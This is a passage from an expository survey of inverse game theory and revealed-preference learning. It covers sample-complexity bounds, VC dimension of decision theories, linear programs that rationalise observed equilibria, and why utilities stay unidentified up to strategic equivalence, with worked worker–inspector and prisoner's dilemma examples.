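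The sample bound for the algorithm comes from the same picture. Fix a pair of goods and consider the band of price ratios just below the true ratio of values, wide enough that an informative purchase falls in it with probability *δ*/*n*², where *n* is now the number of goods. One such purchase is enough to push the lower bound into the band. After that, prices that could still mislead the forecaster from below turn up with probability at most *δ*/*n*². The chance that *m* purchases all miss the band is (1 − *δ*/*n*²)^*m*, which is itself at most *δ*/*n*² once *m* reaches

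(*n*²/*δ*) ln(*n*²/*δ*).

The same argument works from above, and the failure probabilities summed over all pairs are of order *δ*. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to goods with diminishing returns by cutting each good into small steps and bounding the ratios between the steps' values, which requires many more observations.

They left open whether the square of the number of goods was necessary. Balcan and colleagues showed that it was not. They note that a linear shopper picks the bundle with the highest score, where the score is a weighted sum with one weight per good. Machine learning already had a method for such problems, the support vector machine. It looks for the smallest weights under which every bundle that the shopper bought beats every alternative by a fixed margin. The number of alternatives is enormous, but it is enough to check the runner-up for each purchase, and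 Balcan and colleagues show how to find the runner-up quickly. A sample of order

(*n* ln(1/*ε*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

is then enough, and they also prove that any method needs a sample of at least order (*n* − 1 + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*. For ten goods with both tolerances at 5%, and leaving out the constants that these formulas hide, the older bound comes to about 15,000 purchases, the newer one to about 660, and the lower limit to 240.

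Other kinds of shopper can be easier to predict. Someone who wants goods only in fixed proportions, say two sugars to every coffee, reveals those proportions in a single purchase, and the number of purchases needed does not grow with the number of goods. With the approach of Balcan and colleagues, the forecaster can still get within *ε* of the best linear forecast if the shopper acts like a linear maximiser on all but a fraction *η* of occasions. But the approach cannot correct a bad functional form, so a forecaster who assumes linear utility for a shopper who wants coffee with sugar may end up with a large *η*.

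### What the record converges to

Another question is whether the inferred tastes converge on the true ones as the record grows, without fixing in advance how long that may take. For shopping data, Andreu Mas-Colell gave conditions in 1978 under which they do, including a limit on how fast demand responds to income, similar to Beigman and Vohra's. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert study the question for experiments in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options.

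*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives an example showing that any finite number of such choices, however large, may not reveal a person's full preferences. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person always prefers the larger one. The experimenter offers pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, there is a smallest fraction offered so far, say 0.01. A utility function that starts at 2 for the option 0, falls to 0 at 0.01 and then rises steadily to 1 at the option 1 fits every answer, yet it ranks 0 above 1. If later questions include smaller fractions, the initial fall has to be steeper, but a function of this kind still fits. If the experimenter had the answers for all the fractions at once, continuity would force 1 to be at least as good as 0.

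The 2019 paper gives two conditions that, together with a technical one on the set of options, prevent this. First, preferences must be locally strict, which means that whenever the person likes *x* at least as much as *y*, there are options *x*′ and *y*′, arbitrarily close to *x* and *y*, with *x*′ strictly better than *y*′. This excludes thick bands of indifference, including total indifference. Second, the class of possible preferences must be closed, which means that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. The plunging utility functions break this second condition because each is locally strict, but they converge to a preference that isn't locally strict, since it treats 0 as exactly as good as every other number.

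The remaining condition is that the options offered must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter must eventually ask about every pair of offered options. The two-price record above fails a similar condition for purchases, and would still fail it no matter how long the record became.

Under these conditions, the experimenter can pick any preference that fits the record at each stage, and the picks will converge to the same limit as the record grows. If the person's actual preference is in the class, the limit is that preference. Chambers and colleagues show that the conditions hold for choice among bundles of goods if the person strictly prefers a bundle with more of every good and satisfies a mild form of transitivity. They also hold for choice among lotteries if the person maximises expected utility and is not indifferent to everything.

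People also make mistakes, and their answers may then fit no preference. For this case, Chambers and colleagues draw the pairs at random and choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This estimate also converges to the true preference if the person chooses the better option more than half the time and exact ties almost never come up. The experimenter does not need to know how often the person errs, or on which questions.

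Recovering a person's preference may not recover their utility function, because rescaling can flatten the function towards total indifference without changing the preference. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) therefore ask when an experiment that recovers the preference also recovers the parameters economists care about, such as the person's beliefs and attitude to risk. For bets that pay different sums in different circumstances, they find that it does under many standard theories, provided the person always prefers a bet that pays more in every circumstance.

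### Theories that are too flexible to learn

A limit result does not show how many choices an experimenter needs. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, answer that question for bets on an uncertain event. They use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the counterpart of the fat-shattering dimension for yes-or-no answers. A theory's VC dimension is the size of the largest questionnaire for which the theory can explain every possible set of answers. A theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of observations needed grows in proportion to it.

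Basu and Echenique compare three theories of how people value a bet when they aren't told the odds. They measure payoffs directly in utility to isolate the role of beliefs. In expected utility theory, a person has one set of probabilities and values a bet by its average payoff under them. The VC dimension then equals the number of states of the world, so with ten states, any set of eleven questions has at least one pattern of answers that the theory can't explain.

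Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a way that no single probability distribution explains. The other two theories were developed to account for this. In Choquet expected utility, the weight a person puts on "red or blue" need not equal the sum of the weights on red and on blue. The theory's VC dimension is finite, but it is at least 252 with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. In max-min expected utility, the person holds a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them. This theory's VC dimension is 2 with two states, but with three or more it is infinite, so the theory is not learnable.

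The jump from 2 to infinity has a geometric explanation. With two states, probability distributions lie on a line segment, so a convex set of them is an interval, with only two endpoints to learn. With three states, the distributions fill a triangle, and the set of beliefs can be any convex shape inside it. If a hundred points lie on a circle in the triangle, a straight line can cut each one off from the other ninety-nine. Each line corresponds to a choice between a bet and a sure payment, and the person takes the sure payment if the set of beliefs crosses the line and the bet otherwise. Any selection of the hundred points spans a convex shape that crosses exactly the lines belonging to those points. Every set of a hundred answers therefore fits the theory, and the same construction works for any number of points.

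This is consistent with the convergence results, even though *Recovering Utility* includes max-min among the theories it covers. For any one person and any one suitable way of drawing the questions, the estimate approaches that person's true preference as the number of questions grows. But the experimenter cannot set a number of questions in advance that will bring the estimate close for every max-min chooser and every way of drawing the questions. Basu and Echenique suggest assuming more about beliefs. If the set of beliefs has only a limited number of corners, the VC dimension is finite again, and so is the number of choices the experimenter has to collect.

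## Finding utilities that make observed play an equilibrium

An observer who knows how everyone plays a game can look for each player's utilities separately. A player's best action depends on what the others do, but the observer already knows the probabilities of the others' actions. The equilibrium conditions only compare that player's own actions, given those probabilities.

### Known odds, unknown utilities

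The condition for a correlated equilibrium was

Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0.

When *P* is known and the utilities *u* have to be found, the equilibrium condition is linear, because it is a sum of the unknown utilities with known weights. Finding a Nash equilibrium is the reverse problem, where *u* is known and *P* has to be found. The unknowns then multiply one another, because *P* is a product of the players' separate probabilities.

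In the worker and inspector game, inspections happen on 40% of days and work on 80%. Write W and S for working and shirking, and I and N for inspection and no inspection. The worker's two conditions, one for each action, are

0.32 [*u*(W, I) − *u*(S, I)] + 0.48 [*u*(W, N) − *u*(S, N)] ≥ 0,

0.08 [*u*(S, I) − *u*(W, I)] + 0.12 [*u*(S, N) − *u*(W, N)] ≥ 0.

The second is the first with its sign reversed and its weights divided by four, so both can hold only as equalities. That gives the single equation for the worker found earlier. If *z* stands for the inspector's utilities, the same steps give

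0.8 [*z*(W, I) − *z*(W, N)] + 0.2 [*z*(S, I) − *z*(S, N)] = 0.

The true differences, −2 and 8, satisfy it. The observer now has two equations for eight unknown utilities.

Knowing how the wage scheme works reduces the number of unknowns. The worker cares about only two things, being paid (worth *w*) and making an effort (worth −*g*), and each cell of the game either includes them or doesn't:

| | Wage paid | Effort made |
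|---|---|---|
| Work, inspection | 1 | 1 |
| Work, no inspection | 1 | 1 |
| Shirk, inspection | 0 | 0 |
| Shirk, no inspection | 1 | 0 |

The worker receives the wage *w* with probability 1 when working and 0.6 when shirking, a difference of 0.4. The worker exerts effort *g* with probability 1 when working and 0 when shirking, a difference of 1. The worker's equation is therefore 0.4*w* − *g* = 0, so *g*/*w* = 0.4.

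### Games with too many cells to list

Kuleshov and Schrijvers apply this idea to games with many players. If twenty players have two actions each, there are 1,048,576 combinations of actions, and each player can have a separate utility for every combination. In a succinct game, a short list of parameters determines all these utilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider games in which the parameters are the values of certain outcomes, and a player's utility is the sum of the values of the outcomes that occur. Their outcome matrix, a table of zeros and ones like the one above, shows which outcomes each combination of actions produces.

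The full matrix is still far too long to write down, since it has a row for every combination. But the observer never needs it. If *v*(*o*) is the value a player puts on outcome *o*, and the players randomise independently, the equilibrium condition reduces to

Σ *v*(*o*) [Pr(*o* | *a*) − Pr(*o* | *a*′)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over outcomes, and Pr(*o* | *a*) is the probability that *o* occurs if the player chooses *a* and the others play as observed. The condition applies to every action *a* that the player sometimes uses and every alternative *a*′. The method works whenever the observer can compute these probabilities quickly, which Kuleshov and Schrijvers call the equilibrium summation property. They show that most of the standard families of succinct games have it:

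| Kind of game | An outcome for one player | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical: only neighbours on a graph matter | The actions of the player and the neighbours | The product of the neighbours' probabilities |
| Polymatrix: a separate two-player game against everyone else | The player's action and one opponent's | That opponent's probability |
| Scheduling: jobs share machines | Sharing a machine with one particular job | The chance that the job's owner picks that machine |
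| Congestion: players share roads or other resources | Using a road along with *L* − 1 others | The chance that exactly *L* − 1 others use it |

When players' actions are correlated, the observer needs a description of play as a mixture of a manageable number of patterns in which the players act independently, and then adds up the conditions from each pattern.

The inverse problem is then to choose values *v*ᵢ for every player *i* that

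minimise Σ *f*(*v*ᵢ)

subject to the inequalities above and Σ *v*ᵢ(*o*) = 1 for each player.

The function *f* expresses any preference among the utilities that make the observed play an equilibrium. With *f* = 0, the task is just to find one such set of utilities, which is a linear program and can be solved in polynomial time. For a polymatrix game with twenty players and two actions each, the program has 1,520 unknowns and 40 inequalities. Rationalising a Nash equilibrium is therefore easy, even though computing one is hard. For correlated equilibria, both tasks are easy.

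A small congestion game shows the method at work. Three drivers choose between a north road and a south road, and each takes the north road with probability 0.6. Let *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ be the delay on the north road when one, two or three cars use it, and *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ the same for the south. For any one driver, the number of other cars on the north road is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36. Since the driver uses both roads, the expected delays must be equal:

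0.16*N*₁ + 0.48*N*₂ + 0.36*N*₃ = 0.36*S*₁ + 0.48*S*₂ + 0.16*S*₃.

When there are many drivers with different habits, a computer can calculate these probabilities by adding one driver at a time. If a new driver takes the road with probability *q*, the chance of *L* cars becomes *q* times the old chance of *L* − 1 plus (1 − *q*) times the old chance of *L*. The amount of computation therefore grows only modestly with the number of drivers.

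The equation has six unknowns, so the observer learns little without further assumptions. If delay is proportional to the number of cars, the equation implies that each car adds about 22% more delay on the south road than on the north. This answer comes mostly from the assumption of proportionality. Kuleshov and Schrijvers add similar constraints for network design games, where the users of a link split its cost.

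### When the structure is unknown as well

So far we have assumed that the observer knows which outcomes matter to which players. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also consider an observer who sees several games and must work out this structure too, choosing from a list of candidates for each game. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones.

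The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "*x* or not-*y* or *z*", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Kuleshov and Schrijvers translate it into an inverse problem as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a player with two actions, True and False. One extra player, the hub, has only one action.
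2. Each clause becomes an observed game. In that game a link joins the hub to one of the three players whose variables appear in the clause, but the observer doesn't know which.
3. Those three players choose the actions that make their parts of the clause true. For the clause above, *x* plays True, *y* plays False and *z* plays True.
4. In the games for clauses that don't mention it, a player plays True once and False the rest of the time.

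A player's utilities may depend on whether it has a link to the hub. In the games of step 4 it never has one and plays both actions, so it must be indifferent between them without a link. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require that no player be indifferent in all circumstances, so every player must strictly prefer one action when it has a link. The player for *x* therefore can't have a link both in a game where it plays True and in one where it plays False. To find utilities that fit, the observer has to pick one part of each clause without ever picking both *x* and not-*x*, and any such choice satisfies all the clauses.

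The problem becomes easy again if the observer knows where the links are. Otherwise it is hard because three possible links in each of *m* games make 3^*m* possible structures. An observer who knows that all the games share one structure, and has a short list of candidates, can test each in turn. The hardness result therefore matters less to someone comparing two or three theories of who affects whom than to someone with no such theory.

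### Utilities that explain everything

Any constant utility, like the earlier table of zeros, satisfies all of these conditions whatever anyone does. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the parameters to sum to one, which is meant to exclude the zeros and fix the scale. This works for the worker's wage scheme, where the parameters are *w* and −*g*. Solving *w* − *g* = 1 and *g* = 0.4*w* gives *w* = 5/3 and *g* = 2/3, which have the right ratio.

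Requiring the parameters to sum to one works less well for the inspector, whose parameters are the value of output and the (negative) costs of wages and inspections. When output is worth 15, these are 15, −10 and −2, which sum to 3, so dividing by 3 normalises them. When output is worth 12, they sum to zero and no rescaling can make them sum to one, so the condition excludes the true utilities. When output is worth 11, they sum to −1. The condition again excludes the true utilities, but it allows the same utilities with every sign reversed, which describe an inspector who likes paying wages and dislikes output.

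In graphical games the sum-to-one condition does not rule out trivial utilities. Every combination of actions produces exactly one outcome for each player, so the probabilities in Pr(*o* | *a*) add up to one for every action, and the differences between any two actions' probabilities add up to zero. A player who values all *d* outcomes equally therefore satisfies every inequality, and setting that value to 1/*d* satisfies the sum-to-one condition. The program therefore cannot test a graphical game against an experiment, because it will always find utilities that fit, even if the subjects chose at random.

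Kuleshov and Schrijvers notice that constant values are a valid solution here. To avoid them, they propose requiring that no value be negative, which loses no generality in these games because adding a constant to every value changes no comparison. They also propose choosing *f*(*v*) = Σ *v*(*o*) log *v*(*o*) "to maximize entropy". But among non-negative numbers that sum to one, this function is smallest when they are all equal. Equal values also satisfy the inequalities, so the program, which minimizes *f*, still selects constant values.

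The worker's game, with four free utilities, confirms this. The true utilities of 6, 6, 0 and 10 normalise to roughly 0.27, 0.27, 0 and 0.45, which gives an *f* of about −1.07. Four values of 0.25 give a lower *f*, about −1.39. Maximising *f* would avoid the constant solution, but maximising a function of this shape is generally hard. The paper's other suggestion for *f*, the sum of absolute values, doesn't help either, because it equals one for every non-negative vector that sums to one.

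Excluding constant vectors would not be enough. A utility of 1 on days with an inspection and 0 on other days, whatever the worker does, also fits any behaviour. The observer has to rule out indifference between a player's own actions, which the condition in the hardness proof does. One way to impose this condition is to require that some chosen pair of a player's utilities differ by at least 1, which only fixes the scale. The observer can solve one linear program for each possible pair and direction. This is practical if each player has few neighbours, and it does not change the hardness result or the linear inequalities.

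### Choosing one answer

Even without the degenerate answers, many utilities usually remain. Barbara and colleagues keep the whole feasible payoff set, but others have proposed ways to choose a single member.

In the earlier example, the worker always works, inspections happen on 30% of days and the wage is 10. Any cost of effort *g* between 0 and 3 makes always working a best reply.

Goktas and colleagues set up a contest between two imaginary players. A "stabilizer" chooses the utility parameters *θ* to make the observed play look as stable as possible, while a "destabilizer" looks for the deviations *y* that would gain the players most. In symbols, the problem is

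min over *θ*, max over *y*, of Σ [*u*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ; *θ*) − *u*ᵢ(*x*; *θ*)],

where *x* is the observed play, *x*₋ᵢ is everyone's part of it except player *i*'s, and the sum runs over players. If some parameters make *x* a Nash equilibrium, the stabilizer's best choices are exactly those parameters. In ordinary finite games the stabilizer faces a convex problem, so an algorithm that alternately improves the two players' choices reaches an answer in polynomial time. To find parameters under which nobody could gain more than *ε* by deviating, it needs a number of steps of order 1/*ε*².

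In the example, the worker's largest possible gain is zero for every *g* up to 3 and *g* − 3 above that. A search that starts at *g* = 1 or *g* = 2 therefore stays there. The method finds a member of the feasible set, but the starting point can determine which one. Goktas and colleagues point out that recovering the true parameters would require a one-to-one match between parameters and equilibria, which fails even in games with a single equilibrium. They also rely on the observer to supply a payoff function with a sensible range of parameters, since the constant solution is as good as any other if the range includes it.

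An extension of the method works when the observer can't read the equilibrium directly from the records. It predicted prices in Spanish electricity data better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. This is evidence that the fitted model forecasts well, but not that the inferred utilities match what the traders wanted.

Feik and colleagues minimise the same sum of gains, averaged over many noisy observations, and show how noise can bring back the constant solution. They compare their approach with a method by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vishal Gupta and Ioannis Paschalidis (2015), which checks whether each player could gain by a small change of action. When observations contradict one another, that method can reduce the contradiction by choosing utilities that barely depend on what the players do.

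In 50 simulated games with twenty firms selling in seven markets, its prediction error rose sharply once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, and adding more noisy observations increased the error further. The sum-of-gains method stayed accurate over a much wider range of noise levels. But it loses this advantage when utility is linear in a player's own strategy, because the two measures are then identical. Utility is linear in this way for mixed strategies in a finite game, so the method wouldn't help with the worker and the inspector.

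### The middle of the set

In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose among the utilities that fit the data. They consider games in which each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. The weights that fit the data form a cone, because they still fit when all are multiplied by the same positive number. The authors choose the incenter, the direction that makes the largest possible angle with the nearest edge of the cone. Each edge comes from an observation, so the incenter best withstands small errors in the data.

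In the example with 30% inspections, the cone contains the pairs (*w*, *g*) with *g* between 0 and 0.3*w*. The incenter bisects the angle between the two edges, which gives *g* ≈ 0.147*w*, or a cost of about 1.47 for a wage of 10. But angles depend on units. If the observer records the cost of effort per ten working days and the wage per day, the edge moves to 3*w* and the same rule gives a cost of 7.2 per ten days, or 0.72 per day. The observed behaviour doesn't favour either choice of units. The middle of the set is the safest choice against small errors, but that doesn't make it especially likely to be true.

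The theorem also requires the cone to have an interior. When the worker mixes, the cone shrinks to the line *g* = 0.4*w*, which has no interior. For large or inconsistent datasets, Cui and colleagues instead minimise a loss function that allows some violations.

The tests of this approach used 50 simulated games of price competition between two firms and 50 of quantity competition between three, each with 500 observed equilibria for training. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true parameter values after normalisation.

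| | Incenter with monotonicity | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Price competition, parameters | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| Quantity competition, parameters | 0.562 | 1.089 |
| Quantity competition, predicted equilibrium | 1.245 | 3.203 |

If normalising means scaling to length one, an error of 0.663 is an angle of about 39 degrees between the estimated and true parameters, and 0.979 is about 59 degrees. The smaller error is an improvement, but the estimate is still far from the true parameters. The best figures come from a version that also assumes monotonicity, a condition on how incentives change with the players' actions that is closely related to there being only one equilibrium. The version without this assumption still beat the rival methods, but by less. On a road network with 76 links, the rival methods couldn't run, and the only comparison was with randomly chosen parameters.

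Better algorithms can remove only some of the remaining error. In the game of quantity competition, the parameters include the level of demand and each firm's unit cost. If the price customers will pay at every quantity and every firm's unit cost both rise by 1, all profits stay the same. No record of quantities, however long, could distinguish the original parameters from the raised ones, so the estimated values depend partly on the selection rule. Feik and colleagues note that normalisation removes only the ambiguity of scale, and that a model can predict perfectly with the wrong parameters.

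### Predicting without choosing utilities

An observer who only wants to predict play may not need to choose utilities. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) look for a distribution of play instead. They too assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. They require the predicted play to have no more regret than the observed play under every possible set of weights, where regret is the most that any player could expect to gain by following a rule such as "whenever I would take the motorway, take the coast road instead".

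Waugh and colleagues prove that this requirement, though it covers infinitely many sets of weights, is equivalent to a finite list of linear constraints. For each possible deviation, the average change in features it would cause under the predicted play must equal some weighted average of the changes that deviations would cause under the observed play. The constant solution causes no problem here, because weights of zero make both regrets zero.

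Many distributions satisfy the constraints, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread. This differs from maximising the entropy of the utilities, which led to the constant solution above. The resulting prediction has two guarantees:

- If the observed play is an approximate equilibrium under the players' true utilities, the prediction is at least as close to equilibrium under them, even though the observer never learns what they are.
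- Among all predictions that satisfy the constraints, it has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens.

The calculation also produces weights that one can read as utilities, but neither guarantee says that they are the players' own.

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour with seven drivers and four routes, which makes over 16,000 possible outcomes. It came close to its best performance after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred eventually did better, but only after about 10,000 observations. They then created four new games by adding a road, adding a driver, making fuel more important or putting roadworks on the main route. The method's log-loss in these games was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for logistic regression on the same features. Uniform guessing scored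 about 6.8 and the true distribution about 2.7. Transferring predictions to a new game requires the further assumption that preferences which give low regret in the old game also give low regret in the new one.

The method also assumes that players have no preference among equilibria with the same regret. The simulated drivers violated this assumption, because their equilibrium was chosen to maximise their combined welfare, and the method couldn't learn their behaviour exactly from any amount of data. In an extended version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) show that adding constraints can preserve each player's utility, and therefore the total.

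They applied a version with these constraints to 2,205 quarterly observations of six hotel chains opening and closing hotels in Texas. It reduced log-loss by 6.3% relative to a baseline that ignored county features, compared with 2.6% for logistic regression. Both methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act in a given quarter. The improvement over logistic regression came entirely from predicting which chain would act, where the chains' effects on one another matter most.

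## What one observed equilibrium leaves undetermined

A record of behaviour does not determine the players' utilities if two different sets of utilities could have produced it. Suppose two players repeatedly choose among three options, and each independently picks every option a third of the time. They may be playing rock-paper-scissors, with a utility of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Or they may be two friends who cannot phone each other and are trying to meet at one of three cafés, with a utility of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Against someone who picks at random, every option is worth 0 on average in the first game and 1/3 in the second. Neither player can gain by deviating in either game, so this behaviour is a Nash equilibrium of both.

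Both cases produce the same record, so any method that infers utilities from it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. A cleverer method or a longer record would not help. This kind of argument can prove the "trivial impossibility results" that Zhang and colleagues complain about. Although the proofs are short, the ambiguity can be large. Here the observer cannot tell whether the players' interests are opposed or identical, even after excluding constant utilities.

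*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett, 2016) turns this argument into a measurement, the diameter of the set of games that fit the data. The diameter is the largest difference in any one payoff between two games in the set. The paper's algorithm solves one convex optimisation problem per payoff to find the two fitting games that differ most in that payoff. If the diameter is small, any game that fits is close to the true one, but if it is large, no method can recover the true payoffs even approximately.

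### Counting what is missing

A short calculation gives the size of the gap. Suppose a player with *m* actions faces an opponent with *n* actions, both players use all their actions, and the observer knows the equilibrium exactly. The player's *mn* utilities fill a table with *m* rows and *n* columns.

Adding a number *W*(*b*) to every entry in column *b* changes what the player gets when the opponent chooses *b*, but not the differences between the player's own actions. The result is a strategically equivalent game. There is one such number for each column, so strategic equivalence hides *n* of the *mn* dimensions. To remove them, subtract the last row from every other row:

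*d*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*m*, *b*).

This leaves *m* − 1 rows of differences with *n* entries each. If the opponent plays *b* with probability *y*(*b*), a player who uses every action must be indifferent between them, so

Σ *y*(*b*) *d*(*a*, *b*) = 0 for each of the *m* − 1 rows, summing over *b*.

Each equation involves a different row, so the equations are independent, and each removes one of the *n* unknowns in its row. The number of dimensions left is

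*mn* − *n* − (*m* − 1) = (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1).

| Game | Utilities per player | Hidden by strategic equivalence | Equations | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 81 |

These counts include the scale of the utilities, which behaviour of this kind never reveals. In a 2 × 2 game, only scale and sign are undetermined, and reversing the sign gives a worker who prefers to shirk when inspected. An observer who assumes that workers dislike being caught therefore knows the worker's utilities up to scale and strategic equivalence. In a 3 × 3 game, three dimensions remain undetermined even after fixing the scale, so the same equilibrium is consistent with games as different as rock-paper-scissors and the search for a café.

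As in the inspection game, a player's own probabilities do not appear in that player's equations. They constrain the opponent's utilities instead.

With more than two players, *n* is the number of combinations of actions the other players can choose. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that this is also the number of dimensions that strategic equivalence hides for each player. If twenty players have two actions each, every player faces 524,288 combinations. One fully mixed equilibrium gives one equation per player, which leaves 524,287 dimensions of the payoff differences between that player's two actions undetermined.

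Players who use fewer of their actions reveal even less. If a player uses only *k* of the *m* actions, the equilibrium gives *k* − 1 equations and *m* − *k* inequalities, one for each unused action. An inequality rules out some utilities but does not normally reduce the number of dimensions. In a pure equilibrium, where each player always takes the same action, no equations remain. If the player always chooses *a*\* and the opponent always chooses *b*\*, the conditions are

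*u*(*a*\*, *b*\*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*\*) for every other action *a*.

These inequalities all concern the single column *b*\*. In a 10 × 10 game, nine inequalities relate ten of the player's utilities and leave the other ninety unconstrained. The observer learns nothing about how the player would respond if the opponent played a different action.

Assumptions about the form of the game can supply the missing information, as knowledge of the wage scheme did in the worker's case. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the number of equations and unknowns in a similar way for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. One equilibrium of an *m* × *n* game then gives *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations, or 18 for the 100 payoffs of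 a 10 × 10 game. If those payoffs depend linearly on unknown parameters, the equations can determine at most 18 parameters, and that many only if the equations are independent.

### Equal incentives, opposite welfare

Watching the players in other equilibria would not reveal the *n* dimensions that strategic equivalence hides. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that, apart from scale, these are the only dimensions that other equilibria would not reveal. The theorem covers rules that transform each payoff separately, with a possibly different formula for each player and cell. Of these rules, the only ones that leave the Nash equilibria of every game unchanged multiply a player's utilities by a positive number and add an amount that depends only on the other players' actions. One of the remaining (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) dimensions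 is the scale, and further evidence about how the players behave could in principle reveal the rest.

Zhang and colleagues consider knowing a game up to strategic equivalence sufficient for most practical purposes. Equilibria don't depend on the part of the players' utilities that this leaves unknown, and an outside party can steer the players towards a chosen outcome without knowing it. But if the outside party wants to choose the best outcome for the players, the unknown part can reverse which outcome that is.

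For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose we subtract 4 from each player's utility whenever the other player cooperates.

| Outcome | Player's utility, original game | Player's utility, altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | −1 |
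| Only the other player cooperates | 5 | 1 |
| Only this player cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

In both games, defecting is better than cooperating by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. The players therefore have the same incentives in both games, and they defect in both. In the original game, each would be better off if both cooperated. In the altered game, mutual defection gives each player 1, mutual cooperation would give each −1, and no outcome gives either player more than 1. A regulator who saw only the defection and forced the players to cooperate would help them in the original game and harm them in the altered one.

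The two games differ in how one player's choice affects the other's payoff. In the original game, my cooperation raises your payoff by 3 or 4, depending on what you do. In the altered game, it leaves your payoff unchanged if you defect and lowers it by 1 if you cooperate. Your behaviour cannot reveal this difference, because you do not control what I do.

The example generalises. Candogan and colleagues prove that any game with a pure equilibrium has a strategically equivalent version in which the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes in pure strategies. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. They first shift each player's utilities so that everyone gets zero in every pure equilibrium, then subtract a large number from a player's utility whenever the others do something that is not part of any pure equilibrium.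 Neither step changes anyone's incentives, but together they make every other outcome worse for somebody and better for nobody. An observer who knows only the players' incentives can therefore never rule out that a pure equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

The problem is milder for a single chooser, because the hidden term is one constant, which cancels when we compare two outcomes for the same person. In a game, the hidden term has a separate value for each combination of actions the others might take, so it cancels only if their behaviour stays the same. Economists often set the utility of an "outside option", such as buying nothing, to zero. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar finding by Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya that this is harmless for welfare analysis in standard models of individual choice, but not when people's choices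 affect one another.

Even for one person, percentage changes in utility are meaningless without a natural zero. Gao compares utility to temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin.

Other data can reveal some of what behaviour leaves undetermined. Ziani and colleagues consider an observer who also learns each player's average payoff in equilibrium, for example from firms' quarterly revenues. In the worker and inspector game, this would determine the value of output, *v*. With a wage of 10, the inspector's average payoff is 0.8*v* − 10, so if the observer knows this payoff is 2, *v* must be 15. One number is enough here because the rest of the wage scheme is known. To recover a game with no known structure, Ziani and colleagues need as many sufficiently different equilibria as the payoff table has cells, along with the payoffs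 in each equilibrium.

### When the record is finite

So far the observer has known the equilibrium probabilities exactly, but with a finite record they have to be estimated. Barbara and colleagues ask how many observations it takes to estimate the feasible payoff set when each of two players has *n* actions and all utilities lie between −1 and 1. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one, which is the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. Each member is a table of utilities, and the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any one cell. The estimate has to be within *ε* of the true set with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

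For exact equilibria, no number of observations is enough in general. Their example has two actions per player, and the worker and the inspector can illustrate it. Suppose the inspector inspects every day. If the worker always works, equilibrium requires only that working under inspection is at least as good as shirking:

*u*(work, inspect) ≥ *u*(shirk, inspect).

But if the worker shirks with probability *π*, however small, the worker is mixing and must be exactly indifferent:

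*u*(work, inspect) = *u*(shirk, inspect).

The first set includes a worker who gets 1 from working and −1 from shirking. The nearest table in the second set gives 0 for both, so the two sets are at least 1 apart, which is half the range of possible utilities. Yet the two records may well be the same. If *π* is one in a thousand, the worker has a 37% chance of never shirking in 1,000 days, and that chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 days. If *π* is one in a million, it takes about three million days. Since *π* can be as small as we like, no finite number of days guarantees an error below 1.

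The cause is the assumption of exact equilibrium. Under that assumption, a worker who shirks on one day in a thousand must be indifferent between working and shirking, although most observers would put the lapse down to a mistake.

Barbara and colleagues consider two ways round the problem. One is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some known probability *π*ₘᵢₙ. The number of observations needed is then of order

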